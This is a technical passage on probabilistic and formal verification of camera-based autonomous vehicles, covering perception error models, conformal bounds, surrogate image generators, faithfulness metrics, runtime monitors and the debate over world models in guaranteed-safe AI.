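| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

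Dividing each row by its total gives probabilities. When the aircraft is heading straight, the network's output is correct with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675. These probabilities replace the camera and the network, and the closed loop becomes a *Markov chain*, a system whose next state depends only on the current state and chance.

In a two-step example, an aircraft starts in the middle of the taxiway, heading straight. Combining the published errors in position and heading gives a probability of 0.61 that the controller correctly goes straight, 0.27 that it turns right and 0.12 that it turns left. After a right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading right. A second right turn, which has probability 0.037, takes the heading past the permitted 35 degrees. The chance of failing this way within two steps is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1 per cent.

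PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, adds up the probabilities of all such paths, and took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps. The time does not depend on the size of the network, because the network appears only as a table. But the probabilities are estimates from a finite number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the result, but that computation did not get past four steps in two hours.

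They also tested a guard, which checks the network's internal values and rejects images the network is likely to misread. It accepted 82.1 per cent of the images, and the network's heading accuracy on these was 76 per cent, compared with 70 per cent without the guard. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and in their published model it stops trying after ten rejections in a row. The model treats rejections as independent, so the probability of this happening at any one step is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. In fog, however, successive images would probably look much alike, and the guard might reject all ten.

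### Errors that last for a whole run

The Markov chain draws a new perception error at every step, as if each image came from a different day. This assumption can change the result completely.

Suppose a perception head misreads 0.1 per cent of images, and a run takes 320 images, which is 16 seconds at 20 images per second. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a run is

1 − 0.999³²⁰ = 0.27

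More than a quarter of runs then contain an error, but almost always an isolated one, which does the braking car little harm.

Now suppose the head misreads every image on one run in a thousand, perhaps because the sun is low, and reads every image correctly on the rest. The error rate per image is still 0.1 per cent, but only 0.1 per cent of runs contain any error, and in those the car may never brake. If errors were independent, the probability of even 20 in a row from a given point would be 10⁻⁶⁰. The independent model therefore greatly overstates how many runs contain an error and assigns almost no probability to the runs that end in a crash.

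The size of a test set can be equally misleading. If 100,000 images come from only 312 runs, there is a 73 per cent chance that none of those runs is a bad one. Adding more images from the same runs would not lower that chance.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measured the effect of this assumption on TaxiNet. They split the images into bright and dark ones, on which the network got the heading right 91 and 54 per cent of the time. A *scenario* is a stretch of 20 steps in one kind of light, with its own confusion matrix. The aircraft has at least a 90 per cent chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, and an error means straying too far from the line:

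| Light during two scenarios | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn anew at every step | 30.7% |

The last row uses the pooled data, as the earlier method did. Its figure is ten times the risk for an aircraft that taxies in bright light and little more than half the risk for one that taxies in the dark.

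Watson and colleagues give an error bound for cases where the order of the scenarios is not known in advance. Suppose that every scenario, starting from any state distribution that meets a certain condition, causes an error with probability at most ε and otherwise ends in a distribution that also meets it. Then k scenarios in any order cause an error with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 5 per cent and ten scenarios, the bound is about 40 per cent. It is not tight, but it covers every possible sequence of bright and dark stretches.

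Within each scenario, the model still treats errors as independent from step to step. Separating bright from dark images removes the one shared cause the researchers knew about, but a long shadow or a dirty lens can also affect many images in a row. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also redraws the environmental condition at each time step, although it includes checking whether the guarantee holds in a new deployment as part of the problem.

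### Error bounds with a stated confidence

A detection probability estimated from a few images may be far from the true one. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) therefore groups states into bins and gives each bin an interval for the probability that the perception component detects an object rather than missing it. To hold all the intervals at once with confidence 1 − α, each of the |S| bins needs confidence 1 − α/|S|. With 100 bins and an overall confidence of 95 per cent, each bin needs 99.95 per cent. A verifier that allows every value in these intervals gets a result that is conservative with the stated confidence. However, the model assumes that the chance of a detection depends only on the current state, so a detector that fails throughout a foggy run does not fit it.

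*Conformal prediction* bounds the size of an error without assuming a particular distribution of errors. An engineer measures n errors on calibration data, sorts them from smallest to largest, and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound. For 99 errors and α = 5 per cent, this is the 95th smallest. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the bound.

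This works only if the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but successive camera images are not, because neighbouring images resemble each other and shuffling would destroy that pattern. Images from a sunny calibration drive are also not exchangeable with images from a rainy new drive.

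One way to handle the resemblance between images is to treat each run as a single data point and record only its largest error. If 99 calibration runs and the next run are exchangeable, the 95th smallest of the 99 recorded errors bounds every error in the next run with a probability of at least 95 per cent, even if errors within a run are related. But 99 runs provide only 99 data points, no matter how many images they contain, and one difficult moment can set the bound for the whole run.

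A bound that varies with the state avoids some of this waste. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses such a bound for a car climbing a hill and obtains significantly smaller reachable sets than time-dependent conformal bounds give. The borders between regions affect the result, because a region that mixes easy and hard states gets the large bound of the hard ones. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and Turnquist, 2025) chooses the borders with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best divisions found so far. More regions also require more data. For five bounds to hold together with probability 95 per cent, a simple calculation requires each to hold with probability 99 per cent.

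### Has the problem only moved?

One objection to contracts is that they leave the problem of modelling the camera's images unsolved. The set M(s) must contain the estimate for every image the camera can deliver in state s, and nobody can write down the set of those images. Proving conformance with a verifier still requires a geometric model or a trained generator, while testing it on samples gives a statistical result that depends on where the samples came from.

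The objection is correct, and a fitted bound is not a contract even if it is called one. Contracts also lose information about how errors at successive steps are related. A generator with fixed latents preserves this relationship, whereas a contract allows any error within its limits at every step. A network that turns images directly into steering commands has no estimate to bound, although an engineer could bound its command for each state instead.

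Still, a contract for the taxiing aircraft limits two numbers instead of 128 pixels, and an engineer can plot it, compare it with labelled data and see in which states it fails. The engineer can do this even when the perception system is far too large for a network verifier. Unlike an image model, the contract also gives developers a specific target, such as errors below 1 metre and 2 degrees.

The vehicle can also use a contract while it drives. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) uses a learned function that takes the estimate and returns a bound on its error, so that the controller can allow for the error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) combines a measure of risk with the *preimage* of a contract, which is the set of true states that could have led to the current estimate. If a contract limits the error to 10 per cent of the true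 distance, an estimate of 20 metres means that the true distance is between 18.2 and 22.2 metres, and a cautious controller would act on 18.2.

A system can also use preimages to detect that perception has violated its contract. Suppose a car drives at 15 metres per second and estimates the distance to an obstacle as 30 metres, then as 36 metres 0.05 seconds later. Under the same 10 per cent contract, the first estimate puts the true distance between 27.3 and 33.3 metres. The car has since moved 0.75 metres closer, so the distance must now be between 26.5 and 32.6 metres. But the second estimate puts it at 32.7 metres or more. No true distance fits both estimates, so at least one violates the contract, and the car can switch to a backup controller.

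A steady error is much harder to notice. If the true distance starts at 30 metres and every estimate is 20 per cent too long, the estimates 36, 35.1, 34.2 look like those from a car approaching a slightly more distant obstacle. With exact knowledge of the speed, the same check would not detect a contradiction until the car was about 8 metres from the obstacle. At 15 metres per second the car needs 14.6 metres to stop, so catching this error in time would require a second source of information, such as radar.

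## From the modelled camera to the real one

A proof about a surrogate system shows that the vehicle is safe if its images come from the surrogate. A real camera will almost never produce exactly one of those images, because even the small taxiing image would have to match in all 128 pixels. The proof can still apply to the real camera, because only the controller's action has to match, and only approximately.

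### Adding a margin to every action

Suppose that, for every state s the vehicle could reach and every image o the real camera could deliver there, the surrogate G can produce at least one image that leads the controller C to almost the same action:

|C(o) − C(G(s, z))| ≤ ε for some allowed latent z

The verifier can then add a margin of ε at both ends of every action range. If Z is the range of latents, the reachable sets become

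Rₖ₊₁ = { f(s, C(G(s, z)) + w) : s in Rₖ, z in Z, |w| ≤ ε }

The step-by-step argument for coverage still works with the widened sets. In any state of Rₖ, the real vehicle's action differs by at most ε from an action the surrogate allows, so its next state lies in Rₖ₊₁. If none of the widened sets contains an unsafe state, the real vehicle is safe.

Suppose again that, for the braking cell with distances from 30 to 30.6 metres and speeds from 15 to 15.3 metres per second, the surrogate keeps the command between 0.4 and 0.7 throughout the run. With ε = 0.05, the range becomes 0.35 to 0.75. A car that always brakes at 0.35 decelerates at 4.42 m/s² and needs about 27 metres to stop, up from 25, so the proof still succeeds. It fails once ε exceeds about 0.13, because the car may then need more than 30 metres. This limit is the largest difference between surrogate and camera that testers can accept.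 An engineer can find it by raising ε until the proof fails, much as Santa Cruz and Shoukry found the tolerance for their landing controller.

Akinwande and colleagues use a formal definition that already allows for such a margin. It includes a set of disturbances that may alter the motion at every step, which they set to zero in both case studies. In the braking problem, a disturbance of up to 0.27 m/s² in the deceleration has the same effect as an ε of 0.05.

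The transfer depends on several conditions:

- The bound ε must hold in every state of the widened sets, including states that the vehicle reaches only because of the margin.
- The equations of motion must be right, or the disturbance set must cover their errors too.
- If the proof keeps a latent constant during a run, a single value of z must match all the images of that run. If the latent may change at every step, a different z may match each image.

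Ma and colleagues put their margin around the images instead of the actions. This condition is often harder to meet, because a difference between the modelled and real sky counts even if the controller ignores the sky. But the condition doesn't depend on the controller, so it still holds after an engineer replaces the controller.

For a surrogate trained in a simulator, ε is at most ε₁ + ε₂ if every real image has a simulator image whose action is within ε₂ of its own, and every simulator image has a surrogate image whose action is within ε₁ of its own. Tests on simulator frames give information only about ε₁. Akinwande and colleagues train and evaluate their surrogates on simulated frames, so their results can't be used to estimate ε₂.

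No finite set of test images can establish ε for all images. A controller may react correctly to a million photographs and wrongly to the next, perhaps because it is the first to show a misleading side marking. A limit on how fast the controller's output changes with its input would extend the test results to images close to the tested ones. Extending them to all images would require knowing that every possible image lies close to a tested one. That requires a description of the images the camera can deliver, which the surrogate was supposed to replace.

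### What each measure of faithfulness can miss

Researchers therefore estimate faithfulness from samples, and they measure different things:

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | The brightness of each pixel | A small object that determines the action |
| Structural similarity | Patterns in small windows | An error that affects only a few windows |
| Action error | The controller's outputs on real and generated images | Rare large errors, and errors that matter only to another controller |
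| Trajectory deviation | The paths of the vehicle under real and generated images | Failures from starting states that nobody ran |
| Recall distance | Each recorded image and the nearest one the generator can make | Conditions missing from the recordings, and impossible images |

A surrogate can omit a runway marking and still have a low pixel error. Suppose a taxiing surrogate reproduces an image perfectly except for a missing dash, which makes two of the 128 pixels too dark by 0.3. Its root mean square error is √(2 × 0.3² / 128) = 0.0375. The taxiing surrogates in the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues had average errors between 0.032 and 0.041, which do not rule out mistakes of this kind.

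Structural similarity detects some errors that pixel error understates. The GANs scored poorly on the braking frames because they reproduced the scene's average brightness but lost its structure. But structural similarity is also an average, so it can understate an error in a small part of the image. Akinwande and colleagues compute it in windows of 7 by 7 pixels, and a 32 by 32 image contains 676 of them. A distant car of 2 by 2 pixels appears in only 64. If the similarity drops to 0.5 in those windows and is perfect in the rest, the score is still 0.95.

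The action error is closer to what the transfer argument requires. In the hill-climbing task, Geng and colleagues compared two versions of their decoder, one trained with the control loss and one without. The version trained without it had the lower squared image error (0.0023 compared with 0.0029), so an engineer choosing by pixel error would have picked it. But its average action error was 0.248, compared with 0.018 for the other version, and its simulated path deviated from the real one by 3.05 per cent of the state range, compared with 0.07 per cent.

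An average action error is still a poor guide to ε, because ε must cover the worst case. The actions in this task run from −1 to 1. An average error of 0.018 could mean that every action is slightly off, or that the decoder is perfect in 99.1 per cent of states and causes full force in the wrong direction in the other 0.9 per cent. In the second case ε would be 2, the full width of the action range, which is too large to use in any proof.

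Averages of absolute errors also ignore the direction of each error. If a surrogate makes the car brake 0.025 too hard at every step, the deceleration is too high by 0.135 m/s², and after four seconds the modelled car is about 1.1 metres behind the real one. If the error alternates between 0.025 too hard and 0.025 too gentle, the average action error is the same, but the gap between the cars is about a centimetre.

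Trajectory deviation does account for this accumulation, but it depends on which runs the tester tries. Geng and colleagues used 20 starting states per task. In their braking task, the GAN's action error was nearly five times the decoder's, but the paths deviated by similar amounts, 5.3 and 4.5 per cent. One possible reason is that, at each step of the "real" run, they used the recorded frame with the nearest distance instead of rendering a new camera image. This adds error to both comparisons. Feedback can also hide a fault, because a controller that steers back after each mistake keeps the two paths close together until a mistake comes too late to correct.

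### The recall metric

All these comparisons become harder when the generator has latents, because it produces many images for each state. Comparing the real image with a randomly chosen one would penalise the generator for variety that it is supposed to have. Katz and colleagues instead look for the best match. For each training image oᵢ, recorded in state sᵢ, they solve

dᵢ = minimum over z in Z of ‖ oᵢ − G(sᵢ, z) ‖

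where the double bars stand for the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. The same kind of branch and bound that finds the largest steering angle in a cell can find this minimum to a chosen precision. An ordinary search might stop at a worse latent and blame the generator for it.

Katz and colleagues choose a distance r and calculate the recall, which is the share of training images with dᵢ ≤ r. The recall rises towards 100 per cent as r grows. A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel has changed from black to white, or that all 128 pixels are off by about 0.09. They report that errors spread over the whole image are more common.

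The metric confirmed the mode collapse already noticed by eye. The distances were smaller and varied less for the distilled generator than for the adversarially trained one. The distilled generator's worst image, from a state near the limit of the training range, showed an edge line at a slightly wrong angle, while the adversarially trained generator's worst image was missing large parts of a centreline dash.

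A high recall means that the generator can come close to the images in the data set. All 10,000 images show the same 200 metres of runway, so recall can't show whether the generator misses skid marks or wet surfaces elsewhere. It also doesn't penalise impossible images. A generator that could produce every array of 128 pixel values would have perfect recall, but no controller would be safe with it.

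For the transfer argument, the distance between actions would be more useful than the distance between images. For each real frame oᵢ in a test set, a tester could look for the latent z that minimises |C(oᵢ) − C(G(sᵢ, z))|, then record the largest of these minima. The true ε can't be smaller than this number, so a value above the proof's tolerance would show that the proof doesn't transfer. With a grounded latent, the tester can start from the value recorded with the frame. If that value is a sun altitude of 20 degrees, and the image generated for it leads to nearly the same action as the real frame, no search is needed.

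### Fitting the controller instead of the camera

If only the action matters, a surrogate can have good scores even though its images look wrong. Geng and colleagues state their aim in these terms, asking the decoder to match the controller's reaction rather than every pixel. To test how far this can go, they trained the decoder with seven different weights λ on the control loss, from 0 to 100. The table shows three of them, with squared image errors in thousandths and action errors in hundredths:

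| Task | Image error, λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | Action error, λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 1.9 | 1.9 | 16.3 | 3.97 | 1.30 | 1.03 |
| Hill-climbing car | 2.3 | 2.7 | 14.3 | 24.89 | 2.03 | 1.32 |
| Pendulum | 0.8 | 0.6 | 8.1 | 1.81 | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| Braking | 7.6 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 2.65 | 2.54 | 2.46 |

A small weight on the control loss is clearly worth using. At 0.1, the action errors fall, in one task by a factor of 12, and the images are hardly worse. At 100, the actions match about as well or slightly better and the simulated paths stay close to the real ones, but the image error is 2.8 to 10.8 times as large as without the control loss. Geng and colleagues conclude that a decoder trained with such a large weight fits the controller rather than the camera, and they use a weight of 0.1 in their other experiments.

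The transfer argument doesn't rule out the decoder with weight 100, because the proof carries over if the action error is below ε in every state, however strange the images look. But the engineer knows the error only in the tested states. If the generated images resemble photographs, the engineer has some reason to expect the match to continue between those states, because the decoder has learned how the scene changes with distance or angle. The engineer has no such reason if the decoder instead produces whatever pixel pattern triggers the right action. A person also can't inspect such images for a missing object.

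In the extreme case, the generated image only encodes the action, and the decoder and controller together act as a formula from state to action. An engineer could fit that formula directly and bound its error. This would be a contract on the command, as described in the previous section, and much easier to verify than two networks with an image between them.

### What a clean test set can establish

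A test set can't prove that ε always holds, but it can limit how often it fails. Call a real image a violation if its action differs by more than ε from every action that the surrogate allows in that state. If each image independently has a probability p of being a violation, n images contain none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p for which this probability is below 5 per cent are implausible, which leaves

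p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

at 95 per cent confidence. With 2,487 independent images and no violation, p is below about 0.12 per cent.

Akinwande and colleagues held back that many test frames for the colour braking problem. They used the frames to score images and did not count violations, so the bound only illustrates what could be obtained from a test set of this size. The bound would also be too optimistic, because the frames come from only 50 simulated drives and frames from the same drive are not independent.

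It is therefore safer to count drives. After fifty drives without a violation, a tester could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 5.8 per cent of such drives contain one. The proof rules out a crash in any drive without a violation, so the same limit applies to crashes. To lower it to one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 drives without a violation.

Fifty drives without a crash would justify the same 5.8 per cent without a proof. The proof is useful when images are easier to collect than dangerous drives. In the braking problem, the picture depends on the distance and the scene but not on the speed. A tester can therefore drive slowly towards a parked car, photograph it at every distance and check each image for violations. Apart from effects such as motion blur, the proof then extends the result to every speed in the verified range. Violations are also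 likely to appear before crashes, since a car can stop in time despite a violation.

These limits hold only for images from the same distribution as the test set. All the braking frames come from one CARLA town. When Akinwande and colleagues recorded them, the controller acted on the true distance instead of its own estimate, so the frames show the states a car reaches when its perception makes no mistakes. A car that has just misjudged the distance may be closer and faster than any car in the recordings.

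Another way to transfer a proof is to bound the difference between the real and modelled paths directly. If the modelled car always stops with 3 metres to spare, and the real car's path stays within 1 metre of the modelled one in 95 per cent of runs, then the real car stops in time in at least 95 per cent of runs. The margin is applied once, to the finished reachable sets, so it doesn't compound from step to step. But each data point requires a complete run with the real camera in the loop. Geng and colleagues mention this approach as future work and say their current certificates hold only for the surrogate loop.

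### Does the model still fit in a new place?

A test set from one runway doesn't show whether the model fits another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* adds a step that measures the fit from new data. Like the conservative models in the previous section, the method describes perception errors with probability intervals. A model checker then uses these intervals to compute a lower bound on the probability that a run is safe.

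The method collects fresh runs in the new environment and checks whether the probabilities there still lie inside the old intervals. Suppose that in one state the old model puts the probability of a correct estimate between 0.7 and 0.9, and that 32 of 40 estimates in the new environment are correct. If every probability is assumed to be equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives about a 90 per cent chance that the true value lies in the interval. If only 16 of 40 are correct, the chance is practically zero. The final guarantee combines a stated confidence that the model fits the new environment with a minimum probability that runs there are safe if it does.

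The main test used a simulated agent that moves towards a waypoint, with only noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. In four data sets from the unchanged environment, the confidence that the model still fitted was between 0.65 and 0.78. It was zero in all ten environments where the estimates had a constant added error. This separates the two groups perfectly, but they were easy to separate because even the smallest added error had cut the success rate from 100 to about 50 per cent. The researchers left out smaller errors because they could not be certain whether the model should still apply.

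The confidence values are also less strict than the theorem behind them, which covers the version of the method that takes the lowest confidence over all states. That value was too low to be useful because some states had few new observations, so the experiments report the median, and up to half of the states may fit less well. The agent in these experiments also has no camera. A second test used images of a car climbing a hill, but it checked the model only under the same image noise as before.

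Despite these limits, the method measures how well the model fits each new environment, whereas most proofs assume that it fits. But it needs a batch of runs from the new environment before deployment, and it can't respond to a fog bank that appears during operation.

### Checking the images during the drive

A runtime monitor checks incoming data while the vehicle operates and raises an alarm when the data look unfamiliar. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, built one for two-armed robots. They trained a world model only on successful runs. The model predicts what comes next from recent images, joint positions and actions, and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. High uncertainty suggests that the robot is in a situation unlike those in training.

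To set the alarm threshold, the researchers smoothed the uncertainty over the last 50 steps, took the highest value in each run and applied conformal prediction to a separate set of successful runs. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a block into a slot, the uncertainty was generally higher when they changed the block's colour or reduced its friction. They also tested the monitor on recordings of real robots handling cables in a data centre, where it detected 3.8 per cent more failures than the next-best learned method with about a twentieth of the trainable parameters.

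The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. If the threshold is set for 10 per cent, at most about one successful run in ten triggers an alarm. The threshold in Chakraborty and colleagues' detector instead limits the share of dangerous images that it misses. Ward and colleagues warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a changed environment can invalidate their error rates, which is a problem because their tool is meant to detect change.

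Ward and colleagues list a world model, two ways to detect failures with it, and a data set of robot runs as their contributions. These support the claim that a world model can be used to detect a real failure while it happens. Akinwande and colleagues cite the work as evidence for a different claim, that failures found in world models recur on real systems. This would be valuable for the camera problem, because a failure found in a surrogate would then predict a real one. Testing it requires a different experiment, finding a failure inside the model first and then reproducing it on the robot.

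A monitor of this kind would also need changes before it could protect the braking car. At 20 images per second, a 50-step window lasts 2.5 seconds, and a car moving at 15 metres per second covers more than 37 metres in that time. The newest steps carry the most weight, so a strong signal may raise the alarm earlier, but a shorter window would be safer. The monitor also detects unfamiliar images, which are not necessarily the ones that cause failures. The controller may handle a strangely coloured car well but fail on a familiar runway marking.

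If the car has an independent measurement of its distance, such as from radar, it can check the condition in the transfer argument more directly. The proof gives a range of commands for each box of states, which in the example above is 0.35 to 0.75, including the margin. As long as the command stays in that range, the car stays inside the computed sets, whatever the image looked like. A command of 0.1 is outside the range, so the car should switch to full braking, which stops it from 15.3 metres per second in about 15 of the remaining 30 metres. If the radar is imprecise and the car could be in any of several boxes, the command must be in the range for all of them. This check doesn't have to recognise unusual images, but it makes safety depend partly on the radar instead of the camera.

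### The wider dispute about world models

The same difficulty is central to a broader argument about AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose to base safety on three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. Seshia is a co-author, as is Clark Barrett, who also worked on the surrogate with the sun's altitude as an input.

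Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), doubts that anyone can build adequate world models for the threats that matter most. He argues that a proof deals with symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model does. For complicated physical systems, people lack both exact enough rules and detailed enough measurements of the starting conditions.

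Dalrymple and colleagues do not require an exact model. A model can leave a quantity uncertain if the proof covers every value it might take, as the verifiers here do with latents and action margins. The 2025 method for new environments also partly answers Dickson, because it measures confidence that the model fits instead of assuming that it does.

The camera work supports Dickson on the central point. Taxiing and braking are about as favourable as physical problems get, with two state quantities, simple equations of motion and one sensor. Even so, Akinwande and colleagues state in 2026 that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera it replaces. Allowing for more images doesn't solve this, because an overly cautious model makes proofs fail.

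His argument is weaker against proofs with a limited purpose. For the braking car, whether the model is good enough depends on a single margin ε, which testers can try to exceed and a second sensor can help to monitor. Engineers can reduce the question to one margin because they know which few quantities describe the car and what counts as a crash. Nobody has a comparable list of states for an AI system that writes software or runs a laboratory, so it is unclear which states such a margin would have to hold for.
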